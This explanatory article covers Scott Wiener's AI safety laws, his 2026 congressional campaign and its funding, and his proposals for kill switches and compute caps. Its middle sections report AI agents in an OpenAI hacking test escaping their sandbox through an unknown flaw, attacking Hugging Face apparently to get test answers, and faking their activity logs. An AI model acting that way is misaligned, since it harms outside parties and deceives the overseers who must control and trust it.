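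CalCompute is still a plan. The law sets up a group to design the cluster, and the Legislature must then fund it. Alan Rozenshtein, Frazier's co-host, doubted that even California could keep up with companies that might soon spend billions of dollars on a single training run, and he feared another failure like the state's high-speed rail project. Wiener conceded that funding was unsettled, but said private partners could contribute and several University of California campuses wanted to host the cluster. A cluster far too small to train a frontier model could still help academics, so Rozenshtein's comparison with the leading labs is too strict a test.

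### SB 53 in practice

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that within six weeks the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, without following OpenAI's own published framework. That framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk. The accusation depends on the law's requirement that companies follow the frameworks they publish. If the law were as Wiener described it on the podcast, OpenAI could have been accused only of poor disclosure.

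In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The models ran as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision. They were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed environment with a single service for fetching software from outside. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

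According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this because the law covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold." Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

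One provision leaves some room for doubt. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, which Senator Scott Wiener's office published before the signing, explained that a developer must report a model it catches lying about its safety controls during routine testing, if the lie materially raises the risk of catastrophe. In late August, after Snow had testified, the research group METR reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A regulator could argue that the provision covers this kind of deception, but would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had risen and that the exclusion for evaluations did not apply to a test of hacking. The Office of Emergency Services showed no sign of taking that view, and told Mission Local in September that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

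In July, Wiener defended SB 53 as a strong law that Newsom would sign. By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, since the earlier bill covered incidents that raised the risk of critical harm even if none followed. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors and is now general counsel of Encode AI, argues that mandatory audits could have helped. The investigation that took place partly supports him. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine only 18 days of activity, though it had noticed irregularities in May, and the researchers agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. An auditor with a legal mandate would have been better placed to refuse such terms.

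Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna repeated that regulation belonged at the federal level.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing and to tighten cybersecurity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he said the safeguards might also be necessary. His concern applies mainly if the state extends the new duties to companies below the $500 million threshold.

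On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general state laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither its caption nor its opening allegations name SB 53. The nuisance claim does not depend on that law, but the state could still use SB 53 in its unfair competition claim, because the unfair competition law lets it sue over business practices that violate other statutes.

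Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and ignoring its internal policies. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out" the company. Bonta can subpoena information about incidents too minor to require reporting under SB 53, but he says OpenAI has responded mostly with public material and redacted summaries.

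## Election to Congress and Wiener's current AI proposals

Wiener launched his campaign for Pelosi's seat on 22 October 2025. Pelosi, who had represented San Francisco since 1987, had not yet said whether she would run again (Broadband Breakfast, *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi’s House Seat*, 2025). She announced her retirement on 6 November. Zhou and Gilman count his early start among the reasons he won (*Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, 2026).

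### The race

Wiener finished first and Chan second in the primary on 2 June 2026, so both advanced to the November ballot, according to ABC7's *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (2026). Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, did not advance. Pelosi had predicted a week earlier that Chan, whom she backed, would do better than people expected, and Barmann (2026) wrote in *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot* that Pelosi was right.

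By September, canvassers were learning how to answer voters' questions about AI. Pho (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* that both candidates wanted to rein it in but disagreed about how. In October they argued on stage over the San Francisco Public Press's AI coverage, and Stoll (2026) complained in *Our AI Reporting Reached the Congressional Candidate Debates* that the facts got lost. Since Chan also favored regulation, Wiener's victory is weak evidence that voters preferred his approach.

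Chan conceded on 4 November because she no longer saw a path to victory (Lopez, 2026, *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi*). Wiener had won by wide margins in parts of the city where many people voted (Waldron, 2026, *Maps*).

### Public First Action and the AI money

Zhou and Gilman reported that campaign filings show at least $18 million spent to back Wiener and $5 million to back Chan. The Phoenix Project, a group that opposes billionaires' influence in San Francisco politics, reported in *The Astroturf Network’s Choice* that Wiener's own campaign had raised $5.7 million by late October, more than twice Chan's total. The group complained that much of Wiener's money came from local tech moguls. But if both totals for Wiener are right, most of the money behind him came from outside his campaign.

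Some of the money came from Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation and receives substantial funding from Anthropic. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) cited Punchbowl News in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, reporting that the group had put "another $3 million" behind him. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an interview Wiener gave to MIT Technology Review, describes more than $3 million that his campaign "received." That can hardly be literally true, because federal law bars corporations, including nonprofits, from giving money to candidates and limits a traditional political action committee to giving a candidate $5,000 per election. A lawful $3 million would have to be independent spending or a gift to a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot donate to candidates.

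Wiener's campaign also worked unusually closely with a super PAC, Families for an Affordable San Francisco. The two shared staff, a fundraising consultant, a pollster and a headquarters, according to a Washington Sun report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrat Is Pushing the Limits of Super PAC Coordination* (2026). Federal rules treat most advertising that a campaign coordinates with an outside group as a contribution, subject to the usual limits, but allow coordination on some other work, such as door-to-door canvassing. Days before the election, Chakrabarti filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission alleging improper coordination between Wiener's campaign and a PAC, according to Gilman's *Election Extra! Saikat Chakrabarti files illegal-coordination complaint about Scott Wiener PAC* (2026). Sharing an office does not prove a violation, which would depend on what the PAC paid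 for and how far the campaign was involved.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). But the company barred the group from using the first donation to influence federal elections, its spokesperson told Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. In July, Anthropic said neither donation could go toward electing a particular candidate, Axios (2026) reported. If Public First Action kept to those terms, the money supporting Wiener came from other donors. The group had ample funds, having raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

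Anthropic's money could still have helped indirectly. As lawyers usually read the tax rules, a nonprofit of this kind must keep its political activity below half of its spending, so spending more on educating the public about AI allows it to spend more on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

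Opponents criticized Public First Action's support for Wiener. According to Newsroom America, he replied that the support reflected his record as the first American legislator to propose AI rules and get them enacted. That claim is too broad, since Colorado passed a law on discriminatory AI systems in 2024, but he was the first to get a frontier AI safety law enacted. He had also introduced SB 1047 long before the group's money arrived. His answer explains why the group would choose him, but not whether he will feel indebted to its donors. His proposals since the election are somewhat reassuring, because limits on AI-driven research would constrain Anthropic as much as any company.

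The best-funded group on the other side was Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favor weaker AI regulation. By April it claimed to have raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It is unclear whether it spent anything on Wiener's race. Despite Leading the Future's fundraising, "pro-innovation" groups had spent less nationally on the 2026 elections by late June than "pro-safety" groups had ($22 million compared with nearly $28 million), according to Transformer figures cited by Fortune (2026).

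### The May platform

Wiener's proposals have become more drastic since his campaign published *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* in May 2026. It called for a federal AI safety regulator under civilian control and national disclosure rules based on SB 53. The largest developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to federal authorities and disclose their complete "model specs," the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. They could withhold trade secrets from the public, but the regulator could read the redacted passages. This access would matter in disputes like the one between California's attorney general and OpenAI.

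He also proposed minimum safety standards, with independent third parties checking that developers meet them. This would bring back the outside audits he had given up to pass SB 53. Developers that broke the standards would face steep fines, and a court could order a developer that violated them repeatedly and willfully to stop development until it complied. Developers that followed the rules could keep building more powerful models.

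Much of the platform concerns the economy. Wiener wants to expand unemployment insurance quickly in case AI displaces large numbers of workers, and to pay for such programs by taxing companies that profit from AI, such as a drug company that makes unprecedented profits by using AI to create scores of new medicines. The tax would be hard to design, since the government would have to work out how much of the profit was due to AI. His more concrete plan for data centers would charge them an extra fee toward new power lines, set federal standards to keep their costs off other customers' electricity and water bills, and speed up approval for those running on clean energy.

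Wiener also argues that the government needs its own AI experts because it cannot regulate technology that only companies understand. He would revive the US Digital Service, a federal technology team, to advise every agency on AI, and pay its staff enough to compete with industry. He would increase funding for safety research and give universities and startups access to public computing power, as he hopes CalCompute will do in California.

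### Why Wiener says time is short

On 5 November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Wiener called it "very concerning" in his MIT Technology Review interview the next day, according to Newsroom America's summary. He had hoped Congress would act before the end of the year but did not expect it to.

Anthropic had given METR access to internal data and staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists METR's main findings. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, wrote that the acceleration was happening "despite CEO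 Dario Amodei's calls to slow down."

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk, so outsiders cannot check them. Many people took the report as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement. That is fair if the term covers any meaningful contribution by AI to its own progress. In the stricter sense, it means a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems more capable. Mowshowitz, who is alarmed by the findings, treats this stricter form as a possibility for 2027. Congress might have time to legislate at its usual pace if the low end of METR's range is right, but a law that took two years could come too late if the high end is.

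In the interview, Wiener backed testing and audits, whistleblower protection and a "kill switch" for AI models. He also wanted a strong federal regulator and pointed to legislation proposed by Ro Khanna, who had signed the 2024 congressional letter against SB 1047. Wiener called the letter "very odd," according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, and said members of Congress had never lobbied against any of his other state bills.

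Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had already introduced a kill-switch bill in the House after the attack on Hugging Face. It would require leading AI companies to build a way to shut their models down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). This could work for models on a company's own computers, but it would do little about copies that other people had already downloaded. The same problem forced Wiener to narrow the shutdown rule in SB 1047.

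### Blocking self-improvement and capping computing power

Wiener went further on 3 December at an Axios event in San Francisco. According to Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, he said Congress should take "very strong action" in its first 100 days, which would mean by mid-April 2027. He called self-improving AI "the definition of loss of control" and wanted to block it until strong guardrails exist, if they ever do. He also proposed a cap on the computing power used for AI research, development and training, leaving companies to concentrate on consumer products and safety research. Unlike the court orders in his May platform, these limits would apply even to companies that had broken no rules.

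A block on recursive self-improvement would be difficult to define. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and a ban on any AI contribution to AI research would outlaw this routine work. A ban on only fully automated research would be less disruptive, but it might not apply until the acceleration that worries Wiener was well under way. A bill would have to set a limit between these two, in terms an inspector could apply inside a company.

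A computing cap seems easier to enforce because regulators can count chips and operations. But researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same hardware, so Congress or the regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain its effect. Companies could also evade it, since chips used to answer customers' questions can run research agents. Safety research would need supervision as well. A company could easily classify a test of its agents' hacking ability as safety research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test.

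The cap would also leave developers in other countries free to train larger models. Wiener answered fears that SB 1047 would drive developers out of California by saying that moving would not exempt them from the law. That answer is less convincing here, because Congress could keep a foreign model off the American market but could not stop a foreign company from training one. A cap with these flaws could still slow the leading American labs and give a new regulator time to write better rules, but 100 days is very little time to draft a cap that works.

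### State laws and federal preemption

Wiener told Mission Local (2026) that "in an ideal world" the country would have "federal AI standards," but he does not want them to cancel state rules. He objects most to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, when Congress puts nothing in place of the state rules. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed. Trump later signed an executive order against state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* quotes Wiener's complaint that the administration and Republican leaders "just want to protect the companies that are helping them."

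Wiener's case for state laws is that states can try out rules before the whole country adopts them. SB 53 is a good example, partly because the Hugging Face attack showed that its reporting rule did not cover a serious incident in which nobody died. Congress can now write a broader rule. States can also try measures that Congress is not ready for. Wiener predicted that third-party audits could return in California under its next governor.

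The counter-argument is that frontier models are a national matter. A company sells the same model in every state, so California's rules affect people who have no vote there, and different states could demand incompatible tests. An attack on the power grid would also cross state borders. The federal government has intelligence about foreign threats that states mostly lack.

This is a weak argument against disclosure laws, because a company can publish one safety framework and use it to satisfy several states. It is a much stronger argument against state limits on development, because if only California capped computing power, developers could train their models in Texas. Wiener's newest proposals therefore most need a single national rule. He could reconcile the two positions with a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states add to it. AI companies will probably ask for more preemption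 in return for accepting a strong regulator, and Wiener has room to negotiate because he opposes only "broad" preemption.

### What a first-term member can do

On 3 January 2027, Wiener becomes one of 435 members of the House of Representatives. He chaired the budget committee in Sacramento, but he will start near the bottom of the House in seniority. Pho (2026) pointed out in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* that having written the country's first major AI safety law does not guarantee him power there.

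Wiener can introduce bills from his first day, look for co-sponsors and propose amendments in his committees. But party leaders and committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing or a vote, and a new member cannot issue subpoenas. Mowshowitz, for example, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and obtain the full METR report. Wiener could urge a committee chair to do that.

Wiener has said he would seek a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one. A seat would give him a public role in hearings and investigations. But House select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor, so he would still need allies on the standing committees that write technology law.

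He may find them, since *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that incoming Democrats were already preparing many AI bills. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) had also found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI, though not necessarily quickly. Wiener's best chance of early influence is probably to get parts of his platform into a senior member's bill, such as Khanna's.

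Any such bill would also have to get past Trump, who has called concerns about catastrophic AI risk a "hoax." Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House if every member votes, so supporters would need many Republicans. The kill switch has the best start of the measures Wiener supports, because the existing bill has sponsors from both parties.
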